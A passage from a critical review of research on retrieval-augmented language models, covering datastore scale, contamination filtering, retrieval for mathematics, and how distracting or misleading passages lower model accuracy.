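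These gains contrast with the results of Wei and colleagues, who also gave Llama-2-7B passages from Wikipedia but saw its Natural Questions score fall by 8.58 points. The two experiments used different search models and numbers of passages. The five worked examples probably matter too, because they show the model how short an answer should be. Shao and colleagues found that the examples worked better next to the question than with the passages in between.

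### The comparison at equal training cost

Shao and colleagues also asked whether a fixed amount of compute is better spent on training or on indexing. Indexing takes much less compute than training on the same text, because the search model has only 177 million parameters and runs only a forward pass, which takes a third as many operations per parameter as training. Indexing all of MassiveDS takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, as many as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 12 billion tokens. The Pythia model of that size was trained on 300 billion tokens.

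For the same amount of compute, models with a datastore did better on TriviaQA and Natural Questions than models without one. With 100 billion tokens to search, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model matched the 12-billion-parameter one. On MMLU and MedQA, all the Pythia models stayed near chance with or without retrieval. OLMo models, which had trained on more and better text, gained from retrieval on both. A model apparently needs some ability to answer such questions before retrieved passages can help it.

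The comparison leaves out the compute used to answer questions. Three passages add roughly 1,000 tokens to every prompt, and an exact search compares each question with every stored vector. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review, makes the same objection. It accepts datastore size as an important resource, but argues that a claim about total resource use must also cover storage, searching, longer prompts and updates. A system that answers few questions could still benefit overall, while one that answers billions might not.

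### Does a larger datastore keep helping?

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that enlarging the datastore brings diminishing returns. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them datastores of different sizes drawn from the same collection. A datastore with one token per model parameter typically produced 91% of the largest improvement they observed, and enlarging it to as many as 20 tokens per parameter added little.

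This conflicts less with the MassiveDS results than it seems to. Even the smallest version of MassiveDS, 1% of the full datastore, held 14 billion tokens, close to the 20 billion in Singh and colleagues' largest datastore. Their figure also describes the perplexity of the correct answer, which improved most for small, briefly trained models, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved more for larger models with more training. As with kNN-LMs, the model that gains most from a datastore can therefore depend on whether the gain is measured by perplexity or accuracy.

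Retrieval can help even when the model has already trained on the retrieved text. When Singh and colleagues filled the datastore with text the model had trained on, retrieval kept 72% to 92% of the benefit it gave with unseen text. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) tested this at a larger scale in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, training five models with 6 to 78 billion parameters and letting each search the collections it had trained on. With retrieval, MMLU accuracy rose from 48.7% to 60.6% for the smallest model and from 76.3% to 81.9% for the largest. Without it, the smallest would have needed an estimated 5.3 times as much training compute to score as well, and the largest 2.9 times.

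The quality of the stored text can matter as much as the choice of source. Fang and colleagues compared two versions of Wikipedia from June 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 59.1% with a widely used version and 69.0% with their own. The usual conversion from web page to plain text often drops tables, lists and information boxes, which hold many of the answers.

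### CompactDS: filtered text and a two-stage search

MassiveDS is hard to use because its vectors take up 12.4 terabytes. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) suspected that most of MassiveDS's web text was unnecessary. They combined two collections of web pages that others had cleaned, and filtered the larger one with a classifier that rates educational value. This cut the web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion. They then added Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code, question-and-answer forums, and educational material extracted from PDFs. The resulting datastore, CompactDS, has 380 billion words in 1.85 billion passages. Only about 2% of those words (7.8 billion) come from its mathematics collection, which contains web pages, theorems and proofs.

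The search has two stages. The first must cover every passage quickly, so it uses compressed vectors. As in a kNN-LM, it searches only the clusters of vectors nearest the query. The software splits each vector into 256 short pieces and replaces each piece with a code for its closest match in a learned list. This cuts the memory for each passage from 3,072 bytes to about 250, and the whole index fits in 456 gigabytes.

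Compression makes the ranking less accurate, so the first stage returns up to 1,000 candidates. The second stage reranks these using uncompressed vectors that a larger model computed in advance and that can stay on disk. The best three or ten passages go into the prompt, with the most relevant one nearest the question. With ten passages, the second stage raised the average score from 53.8 to 55.1. Reranking with uncompressed vectors from the first-stage model gave no gain on average, so the improvement seems to come from the larger model's vectors capturing relevance more accurately.

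### Which text helped with which questions?

Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, with each source alone and with the full datastore. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. AGI Eval draws on exams such as the SAT and LSAT, and MATH contains competition problems. The single-source rows show results with three retrieved passages in the prompt.

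| Datastore | MMLU Pro | AGI Eval | MATH | GPQA physics | GPQA biology | GPQA chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 56.2 | 46.9 | 26.7 | 47.4 | 25.7 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 58.0 | 52.7 | 31.6 | 47.4 | 26.8 |
| Educational text | 47.4 | 56.0 | 45.9 | 35.3 | 50.0 | 26.8 |
| Filtered web pages | 45.1 | 56.8 | 45.9 | 26.7 | 46.2 | 26.2 |
| Wikipedia (2023) | 43.0 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 46.2 | 24.6 |
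| Wikipedia (2018) | 41.9 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 25.1 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Full, three passages | 49.1 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 33.2 | 39.7 | 28.4 |
| Full, ten passages | 53.1 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 29.4 | 47.4 | 29.0 |

On MATH, the mathematics datastore added 5.8 points, or about 41 of the 700 problems, while the two versions of Wikipedia changed the score by +1.5 and −0.8. The mathematics gain is 2.2 standard errors by the unpaired formula, and the Wikipedia changes are well within the range expected by chance. The scores in the mathematics row match those of a separate run with exact search, which averaged 0.9 points more than approximate search on this source, so that row has a small advantage. Even so, text on the right subject evidently helped here, whereas the mathematics textbooks had given kNN-LMs no clear gain on school problems.

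The same small collection of mathematics text remained important inside the full datastore. In a test with three passages and only the first search stage, removing it lowered the MATH score from 50.3 to 47.7, less than a point above the score without retrieval.

The largest improvement, 13.3 points on MMLU Pro, is about seven standard errors and cannot plausibly be chance. On MMLU Pro, MMLU and AGI Eval, the model had to choose an option without first writing out any reasoning. Some of the MMLU Pro gain might disappear if it could reason first. The model did write out its reasoning on MATH, and ten passages still added 9.0 points, or 3.4 standard errors.

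Some scores fell with retrieval. AGI Eval went from 56.2 to 54.6 with the 2023 Wikipedia, a loss of about 13 questions out of 800, which could easily be chance. GPQA biology had a larger drop with the full datastore, from 47.4 to 39.7, but the published percentages fit a set of only 78 questions, so the model went from 37 correct answers to 31. With ten passages, it again answered 37 correctly.

More than ten passages did not help. On MATH and GPQA, scores then fell sharply because the model began to return blank answers.

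Lyu and colleagues estimated how much a better search could add by choosing, from 100 retrieved passages, the three that most raised the probability of the correct answer. With these passages, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.1 on MMLU Pro, compared with 57.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval. This is a generous upper limit, because a few of the 100 passages will push the model towards the right option by chance, and the procedure selects them.

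### Larger models and reasoning models

Lyu and colleagues repeated the test on three other models, with ten passages from the full datastore. The GPQA column combines the three subjects.

| Model | MMLU Pro | AGI Eval | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 → 53.1 | 56.2 → 58.9 | 46.9 → 55.9 | 29.9 → 32.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6 → 42.8 | 48.6 → 52.9 | 13.4 → 16.3 | 28.6 → 31.0 |
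| Qwen3 8B | 49.4 → 60.6 | 65.1 → 67.3 | 56.3 → 60.3 | 37.9 → 37.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.8 → 65.4 | 71.1 → 72.2 | 72.3 → 77.0 | 61.2 → 57.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter model also gained on MMLU Pro and MATH, but about half as much as Llama 3.1 8B. On GPQA it lost 18 of its 274 correct answers, with losses in all three subjects. The drop is only 1.2 standard errors, but it does not fit the paper's summary, which describes consistent gains on all benchmarks and model sizes. The body of the paper acknowledges the exception.

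QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, a carefully checked subset of GPQA with 198 questions. It also improved from 91.0% to 93.2% on MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems. These gains amount to ten questions and eleven problems, so neither is conclusive.

Lyu and colleagues also compare these scores with those of Search-o1, a system in which the same model, QwQ, searches the web repeatedly while it reasons. Search-o1 scored 63.6% and 86.4%, the latter on MATH-500. CompactDS scored higher on MATH-500, but QwQ's score without retrieval was also higher in the CompactDS experiments, at 91.0% against 83.2% in the Search-o1 experiments. The gains from retrieval were about the same, at 2.2 points for CompactDS and 3.2 for Search-o1.

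### CompactDS and web search

A search engine covers far more text than CompactDS, but it helped Llama 3.1 8B less on MMLU Pro and MATH. Lyu and colleagues sent each question to Google, split the ten resulting pages into chunks and put the three most relevant chunks in the prompt. This raised the model's MMLU Pro score from 39.8 to 42.8, while CompactDS raised it to 53.1. On MATH, web search raised the score from 46.9 to 51.4, and CompactDS raised it to 55.9. Web search was slightly better on AGI Eval, at 59.7 against 58.9. With QwQ, the two scored the same on GPQA Diamond, and web search was slightly better on MATH-500, at 94.0 against 93.2.

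The comparison somewhat disadvantages web search. Many web pages blocked the software or failed to load, and Lyu and colleagues removed possible copies of test questions much more strictly from the web results, deleting any paragraph that shared a run of 13 words with the question. Without that filter, web search scored 46.4 on MMLU Pro, still well below CompactDS, so the filter explains only part of the gap.

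### How much of the gain comes from copies of the test?

Popular benchmarks are widely available online, so a datastore built from web pages may contain the test questions and their answers. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500 in open collections of training text. One of those collections, OpenWebMath, also supplies most of the mathematics in CompactDS.

Lyu and colleagues removed a paragraph from CompactDS if its Jaccard similarity with any test question exceeded 70%. This measure compares the runs of 13 consecutive words in the two texts:

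similarity = runs that occur in both texts ÷ runs that occur in either text

The rule removes a paragraph that contains little more than the question, but it can miss one that also contains the solution. A 50-word question has 38 runs of 13 words. If a web page reproduces the question exactly and follows it with a 100-word solution in the same paragraph, that paragraph has 138 runs. The similarity is 38 ÷ 138, or 28%, so the paragraph stays in the datastore. The rule would remove it only if no more than 16 words followed the question. If the solution is in a separate paragraph, the rule removes the question and keeps the solution.

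In an appendix, Lyu and colleagues report average scores for eight single-source datastores before and after this filtering. Scores on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval fell slightly, GPQA rose slightly, and MATH rose markedly, which they suspect is because repeated text disturbs the model's step-by-step reasoning. The removed paragraphs were therefore not the source of retrieval's gain on MATH. The comparison does not measure the effect of solved test problems that the rule left in place, which are the copies most likely to help.

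Fang and colleagues used a stricter filter that discarded an entire document if it shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 problem. The gain on MMLU hardly changed, while the gain on MATH-500 shrank but remained substantial. The filter can still miss reworded problems and those shorter than 26 tokens, but exact copies do not seem to account for most of the benefit. Shao and colleagues likewise found that filtering made little difference on Natural Questions, although it greatly reduced the improvement in perplexity.

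Some retrieved passages solve a problem very similar to the benchmark question without copying it. One GPQA question asks about the proportion of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state in the atmosphere of Sirius. The two-stage search of CompactDS found a worked solution to almost the same question about the first excited state. A filter for copied words would not remove this passage, and a student with an open textbook could fairly use it, but a model that follows it needs to do much less reasoning.

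### Retrieval for mathematics in 2026

Later experiments show that mathematics text does not reliably help with mathematics. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passages from MathPile, the collection that supplied Geng and colleagues' textbooks, or from a set of solved problems. One search at the start lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 82.1% to 75.8% and on MATH-500 from 44.2% to 42.4%. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, stored the step-by-step reasoning that other models had written while solving some 59,000 problems, most of them mathematical. Several results are now available for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama:

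| Study | Datastore | Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Mathematics pages and proofs | MATH | 46.9 | 52.7 |
| Lyu and colleagues | All of CompactDS | MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Fang and colleagues | 1.2 trillion tokens of training text | MATH-500 | 48.7 | 56.7 |
| Shakya and colleagues | MathPile or solved problems | MATH-500 | 44.2 | 42.4 |
| Arabzadeh and colleagues | Stored reasoning, unedited | MATH | 45.9 | 48.1 |
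| Arabzadeh and colleagues | Stored reasoning, as short steps | MATH | 45.9 | 53.5 |

The starting scores are similar, so the differences must come mainly from the datastore, the search or the prompt. The last two rows come closest to isolating one factor, because they use the same reasoning but in one of them a small model had rewritten it as at most seven short steps. This rewriting more than tripled the gain.

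Shakya and colleagues also let the model decide when to search. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 50.6%, but the retrieved text apparently made no net difference. The model searched on 38.8% of the problems, and by the researchers' count retrieval corrected 25 answers and spoiled 25. The net gain of 32 problems therefore came from problems where the model did not search, perhaps because the new prompt changed how it solved them.

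Arabzadeh and colleagues tested stronger models on the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. These problems are newer than the collections used to produce the stored reasoning, so the models are unlikely to have copied answers from it.

| Datastore | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| OpenWebMath | 85.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
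| Wikipedia (2018) | 88.3 | 71.7 | 56.7 |
| Wikipedia (2023) | 90.0 | 76.7 | 41.7 |
| CompactDS | 88.3 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Web search | 83.3 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Stored reasoning, in chunks | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |

OpenWebMath lowered the score of all three models, though GPT-5 lost only a single problem. General web pages about mathematics may be of little help to a model that already knows the material. But small differences in this table are weak evidence, since two versions of Wikipedia gave Gemini scores 15 points apart, and neither is likely to contain much that would help with a competition problem. Arabzadeh and colleagues describe the scores as averages over eight attempts, but every score equals a whole number of problems out of 60, which suggests that each comes from one answer per problem.

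Stored reasoning helped all three models, and Gemini's gain of 16 problems is too large to dismiss. Part of that gain may come from Gemini finishing more of its answers within the experiment's limit of about 16,000 tokens. In the one case that Arabzadeh and colleagues describe in detail, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval broke off before reaching an answer. A hint that shortens the search for a method would help a model that runs out of tokens, even if the hint contained no mathematics new to the model.

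Search software has difficulty choosing the right example. In *MathNet* (2026), a benchmark built from competition problems, GPT-5's score rose from 76.8% to 86.6% when it was given a solved problem that experts had chosen for having the same underlying structure. Examples chosen by vector search helped less consistently, because the software sometimes returned problems that looked similar but needed a different method. The test had only 35 problems.

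Retrieval may be more dependable when a question depends on a published result. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) describes a research-level geometry question that Claude Opus 4.5 answered incorrectly without retrieval. The model found the relevant results and answered correctly when it could search a collection of theorems. This is a single example, but it resembles the factual questions on which larger datastores have helped most, in that the model lacked a specific statement that the datastore contained.

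## Controlled tests of when retrieved passages mislead a reasoning model

To separate search errors from reasoning errors, researchers keep the question fixed and choose the accompanying text themselves.

### One question, four sets of material

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, used questions that doctoral students had written from theoretical research papers published between 2023 and 2025. For each question, the students listed the concepts needed to answer it, such as theorems and formulas. They then collected papers that explain those concepts, and "noise" papers on the same topic that do not. None of the papers states the answer. Each question comes with 6.5 papers on average, and 14 models answered it under four conditions:

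| Condition | What the model receives with the question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-only | Nothing | 55.9 |
| Concepts-only | The list of needed concepts | 75.4 |
| Related-only | The papers that explain the concepts | 62.9 |
| Full-set | Those papers and the noise papers | 51.2 |

The 12.5-point gap between Concepts-only and Related-only measures what a model loses by having to find the concepts in the papers. The 11.7-point gap between Related-only and Full-set measures distraction. Ying and colleagues use "retrieval loss" in one place for the first gap alone, but the retrieval losses in their results, which average 24.2 points, are the sum of both gaps.

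| Model | Instruction-only | Concepts-only | Related-only | Full-set | Lost to distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 57.0 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 49.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 45.2 | 13.9 |
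| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 41.8 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 12.0 |

The relevant papers raised the score of all 14 models. With the noise papers added, 12 of the 14 scored lower than they had with no papers. Distraction lowered those 12 models' scores by between 9.9 and 19.3 points, but it hardly affected GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Overall strength does not explain the difference, since Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Flash without papers and far worse with the full set.

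### How added text changes the reasoning

Ying and colleagues attribute these losses partly to what they call a mode-switching failure. A model that could have solved the problem without documents abandons that approach when it receives them, but fails to build a sound argument from them. It may cite a passage that looks relevant and then apply a generic method, or replace a procedure described in a paper with a familiar rule of thumb. Each step can look reasonable even though the whole argument is wrong.

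The scores are better evidence that documents can hurt than that mode switching is the cause. To study the reasoning, Ying and colleagues had another language model compare the concepts five of the models used with the ones they needed. The models used about 28% of the needed concepts whether they received no papers, the relevant papers or the full set, but 69% when they received the list. Yet the relevant papers raised the five models' average score from 55.2 to 61.7, so this measure misses some of the ways documents help.

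Missing text could also explain some of the apparent distraction. Ying and colleagues shortened long inputs to 30,000 characters by default, deleting the middle. If they applied this limit to all the papers together, adding noise papers may have led to the deletion of text that the model needed. But GPT-5.2's performance barely dropped, so this is unlikely to be the main cause if every model received the same shortened text.

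The high scores without documents are surprising, because the students kept a question only if an offline model, such as DeepSeek-R1, had failed it three times without the concepts. But a model that answers a question correctly half the time will still fail it three times in a row one time in eight. Evidently the models could answer many of the questions from their own knowledge, which is why adding documents could turn correct answers into wrong ones.

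### Searching in the middle of reasoning

A system can also search when the model gets stuck, instead of supplying all the text at the start. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, built such a system for models that write out thousands of tokens of reasoning. A small classifier divides the reasoning into steps of about 127 tokens. After each step, the system computes an uncertainty score from three signals:

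uncertainty = 0.40 × stated doubt + 0.35 × entity uncertainty + 0.25 × disagreement

The first signal is the model's rating of its own confidence, from 0 to 100. The second is whether searching the datastore for each name in the step returns sparse or ambiguous results. The third, used only at critical steps, is how much three sampled alternative continuations disagree. A trained network then uses the score, the reasoning so far and any earlier searches to decide whether to search again. If it decides to search, the system inserts the retrieved text between two steps and the model continues.

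Guo and colleagues compared this with a single search before reasoning and with IRCoT, an earlier method that searches after every sentence. They used three benchmarks whose questions require several linked facts. The table shows F1 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with the average number of searches in brackets.

| Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
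| No retrieval | 48.7 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| One search at the start | 59.4 (1) | 62.8 (1) | 60.1 (1) |
| IRCoT | 65.4 (3.4) | 67.9 (4.1) | 66.2 (3.8) |
| Search when uncertain | 71.2 (1.8) | 71.8 (1.9) | 69.7 (1.7) |

The new system beat IRCoT by 3.5 to 5.8 points with about half as many searches. On MuSiQue, its advantage grew from 3.2 points on questions with two linked facts to 8.4 on those with four. Guo and colleagues also tested random triggering in place of the uncertainty score. F1 fell from 71.2 to 62.7 even though the number of searches stayed at 1.8, which is the clearest evidence that timing matters.

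The comparison with IRCoT is harder to interpret, since the new system had trained on about 20,000 examples and also writes better search queries. But training on the benchmark it was tested on explains only part of its lead, because a version trained on HotpotQA still scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, 3.5 points above IRCoT.

Retrieval did harm when the system inserted text while the model was still exploring strategies, which could commit it to a hypothesis too early, and when the text contradicted sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues sorted 847 failed questions into three groups, attributing 43% to missing text in the datastore, 31% to searching during exploration and 26% to badly worded queries. The inserted text contradicted sound reasoning in 18% of failures, but the three groups already add up to 100%, so this 18% must overlap with them or come from a separate count. The percentages do not show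 how many of these questions the model would have answered correctly without the inserted text.

### Questions about a fictional world

Retrieval can help most when the model cannot know the answer. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) tested this with The Dark Eye, a German role-playing game set in the fictional world of Aventuria. Their datastore held three of the game's sourcebooks, about 1.13 million tokens. With a language model's help, they wrote 585 questions that can each be answered from a single section. They wrote another 30 by hand that require several sections. The model they tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could search repeatedly before answering.

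A larger Qwen model graded the 585 answers from 1 to 5, and three people who know Aventuria well graded the other 30.

| Setting | 585 single-section questions | 30 multi-section questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, 30-billion-parameter model | 1.34 | not tested |
| No retrieval, 235-billion-parameter model | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| Retrieval, with reasoning | 3.41 to 3.72 | 2.78 to 3.01 |
| Retrieval, without reasoning | 3.90 | 2.78 |

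Every retrieval setting beat both models without retrieval. Without retrieval, the larger model did no better than one an eighth its size, because it also invented its answers. The few correct answers without retrieval concerned facts that also hold in the real world, such as how mangroves take root. Even with retrieval, between 14% and 20% of the answers to the single-section questions received the lowest grade, depending on the setting.

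Written-out reasoning seemed to hurt on the simple questions and help slightly on the harder ones. The grading probably explains part of the apparent harm on simple questions, because the grader tended to give longer answers lower marks and answers without reasoning were the shortest. Hauck and colleagues also found that the grader sometimes gave a 1 to answers that a person rated 3 or 4. On the harder questions, the best reasoning setting led by only 0.23 points, which is weak evidence with 30 questions.

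### Does retrieval help mainly where the model is ignorant?

Models know some real subjects better than others. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested this with PopQA, about 14,000 questions on subjects whose popularity they measured by Wikipedia page views. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on popular subjects, but on the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters answered 16% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 19%.

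Mallen and colleagues then put one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in GPT-3's prompt. This corrected a wrong answer on 17% of all questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it helped but only 14% of those where it hurt, so most of the harm came from searches that failed to find the answer. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) similarly found that ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy on popular questions, while passages known to support the answer helped every model.

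These counts make it possible to estimate when retrieval pays. Let a be the model's accuracy without retrieval, f the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and s the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − a·s

Retrieval therefore raises accuracy when

a < f / (f + s).

GPT-3 answered 34% of the questions correctly without retrieval in this test. Retrieval corrected 17 of every 66 wrong answers, so f is 0.26, and spoiled 10 of every 34 right ones, so s is 0.29. The threshold is then about 0.47. If both rates stayed the same, retrieval would help on groups of questions where GPT-3 was right less than 47% of the time and hurt on the rest. The rates vary with the question, the search and the model, but the formula explains why retrieval is risky for popular subjects, because the model already answers many of those questions correctly and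 retrieval can spoil those answers. For Aventuria, a is close to zero, so there are almost no right answers to spoil.

Mallen and colleagues used this pattern to retrieve text only for subjects below a popularity threshold. Their best system, which combined retrieved passages with background text generated by GPT-3, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any system that used the same method for every question. Always choosing the better of GPT-3's own answer and its answer with the retrieved paragraph would have reached 51%.

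A subject's popularity still predicts how much some newer models know about it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of reference facts that a model produces, for 600 subjects in three popularity groups. From the least to the most popular group, recall rose from 24% to 39% for GPT-5.4 and from 26% to 36% for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout's recall was between 6% and 8% in all three groups.

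Retrieval can also help a model that is strong overall, because the benefit depends on whether the model can recall the particular fact it needs. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, one search at the start raised F1 on MuSiQue by 10.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and by 10.3 points for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, even though the larger model had scored 7 points higher without retrieval. The list of concepts in the four-condition test added 18 points even for GPT-5.2. Fang and colleagues showed that retrieval can help even when the text comes from the model's training data. A model may fail to recall a fact it was trained on, or fail to recognize that the fact applies.

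### Irrelevant passages

How often retrieval turns a right answer into a wrong one depends on the passages and on how the model uses them. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added useless text to 11 benchmarks. One version added a random document, and another added a hard distractor, which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows scores with no added text, with a random document and with a hard distractor, in that order.

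| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 / 72.0 / 69.8 | 87.7 / 81.3 / 83.2 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6 / 76.5 / 76.3 | 76.0 / 69.8 / 41.4 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 / 75.3 / 73.2 | 93.0 / 86.7 / 90.0 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.7 / 39.9 / 60.7 | 82.7 / 60.0 / 59.3 | 70.0 / 68.0 / 16.2 |

All four models lost accuracy even with a random document. Hard distractors usually hurt more, but their effect varied greatly by model and benchmark. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 50 points on MuSiQue and DeepSeek-R1 lost 13, but on AIME DeepSeek-R1 lost more.

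Lee and colleagues' report of a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art" models is misleading. The figure comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and depends on the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if a single score is near zero. That model scored 0.8 on one tool-use benchmark, and its drop is about 45% with an ordinary average.

Lee and colleagues found that giving models a search tool and a calculator raised scores on clean questions, but when the prompt contained useless text, models with the tools scored lower than the same models without them. They suggest that the models relied on whatever the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps. Telling models to ignore irrelevant text made little difference to scores. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Qwen3-4B with hard distractors from 24.6 to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying useful information raised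 it further, to 33.4. The published comparison covers only prompts with useless text, so the model may have improved at the tasks in general as well as at ignoring distractors.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam. An irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, whether or not a model reasoned before answering. Reasoning models lost a smaller share of their correct answers, at most about a fifth, because they started from a higher accuracy of 66.5%. Models without a reasoning mode started from 44.3% and lost at least about a quarter.

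### How many distractors does it take?

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the number of distractors (passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer) while keeping the total length fixed, usually at up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer, and the rest was distractors mixed with either filler or random text. Accuracy fell most steeply when distractors replaced the first 10% of the filler or random text. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, that first 10% caused 58% of the total loss.

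Their explanation comes from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Each passage gets a score, and its weight grows exponentially with that score. Suppose the right passage scores 9, an on-topic distractor 8 and a filler passage 1. Among 100 other passages, of which h are on-topic distractors, the right passage receives this share of the attention:

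share = 1 ÷ [1 + h·e⁻¹ + (100 − h)·e⁻⁸]

The share is 97% with no on-topic distractors, 21% with ten, and 3% with a hundred. Removing half of the hundred would raise it only to about 5%. This fits another of their findings, that filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt unless it removed nearly all the distractors.

These results are less informative about prompts with three to ten passages. At 128,000 tokens, a tenth of the text is roughly 100 passages, so the steep initial fall does not mean that a single bad passage causes most of the damage.

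### False passages and true passages about the wrong case

A passage can also mislead by supporting a specific wrong answer. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for insufficient information. A question might ask for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015. Each question has a correct passage, a true passage about another year, place or subject, and a false passage that gives the value from that other case as the answer. The last two therefore support the same wrong answer.

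They tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage:

| Passages in the prompt | Answers that changed to the supported wrong option |
|---|---|
| True passage about another case | 29.3% |
| False passage | 75.4% |
| Correct passage and true passage about another case | 0.9% |
| Correct passage and false passage | 21.0% |

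Adding a correct passage almost eliminated the errors caused by true but inapplicable text, because the two passages do not conflict. It helped less against a false passage, and the effect depended on their order. The models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first.

Following a false passage is sometimes reasonable, because developers who add retrieval usually want new text to override what the model learned in training, and the model may have no way to tell an update from an error. The true passages are a fairer test, since each one states which case it describes. On a sample of 200 questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of these passages as inapplicable. When they did, they still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions.

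Telling the models to use only applicable text, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved the errors from true but inapplicable passages. But most of the reduction came from abstaining, and accuracy fell even when the correct passage was present. These models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models.

### Passages that lack the answer

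A system that must rely on retrieved text should say when that text lacks the answer, but models often invent an answer instead. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a question about how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

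*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) measured how often models invent information when asked about people or things that do not appear in the supplied documents. With 128,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-V3 did so 30.4% of the time, although it scored 88.3% on questions that the documents could answer. Accuracy on answerable questions therefore does not reveal these errors. As the text grew longer, the rate of invention rose from 10.2% to 78.6% for GLM-4.6 but fell for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000.

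### Developers' scores with search

Developers sometimes publish scores with and without tools, but these seldom isolate the effect of retrieval. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online summary of the company's results. The tools included both web search and code execution, so the 7.9-point gain may come partly from calculation. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark, and counted an answer as wrong if a review confirmed that the model had found it in such a source.

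LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a larger gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 42.7% to 60.0%. DeepSeek does not specify which tools the model had, so this gain cannot be attributed to search either.
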